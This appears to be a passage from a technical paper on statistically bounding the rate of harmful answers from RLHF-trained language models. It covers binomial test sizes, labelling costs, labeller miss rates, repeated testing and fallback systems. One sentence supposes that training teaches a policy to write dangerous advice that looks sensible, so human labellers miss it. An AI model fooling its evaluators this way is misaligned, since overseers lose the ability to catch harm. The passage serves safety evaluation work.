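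For a limit of 1% harmful answers with δ = 5%, the binomial test from earlier allows 29 harmful answers among 4,000. If each label takes two minutes, one round of labelling takes about 133 hours. Dai and colleagues report average pay of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, so the round would cost about $940 to $1,210. Medical or security experts would cost far more, but the expense is small compared with training a large model.

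Suppose labellers miss one harmful answer in five. To establish that the true rate of harm is below 1%, developers must show that labellers mark answers as harmful at a rate below 0.8%. That takes at least 373 answers with no harm found, compared with 299 if labellers missed nothing. This correction works only if developers know how often labellers miss harm. If training has taught the policy to write dangerous advice that looks sensible, labellers may miss nearly all of it, and labelling more answers the same way won't reveal the problem.

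Anchoring the scale requires one extra judgement for each answer in the training data. It makes the limit meaningful and automated tests more useful between rounds of human labelling. However, people in the study by Dai and colleagues agreed on safety only 67% of the time, so where to place the zero is disputed. A comparison with a trusted model on the same prompts needs no zero, because the prompt-dependent offset b(x) cancels. That comparison limits only the increase in harm, so the trusted model's own harm must already be acceptable.

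Developers can repeat the test as conditions change, but each test is another chance to approve an unacceptable model. With twelve independent monthly tests at δ = 5%, a model that was over the limit all year would have up to a 46% chance of passing at least once. To keep the total chance at 5%, developers could set δ to about 0.4% for each test. A 1% limit would then require at least 546 harmless answers each month, or 6,552 over the year. A sudden change could still cause harm for up to a month before the next test.

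A safe fallback limits the damage when a test fails or monitoring raises an alarm, but the benefits of the newer system are lost while the old one is in use. Both HC-RLHF and conformal policy control assume that the older system is still acceptable. However, a new way to get dangerous instructions from the newer model may also work on the older one. Developers therefore need to include the fallback in each new round of tests and have another option, such as human review or a shutdown, in case the fallback fails.
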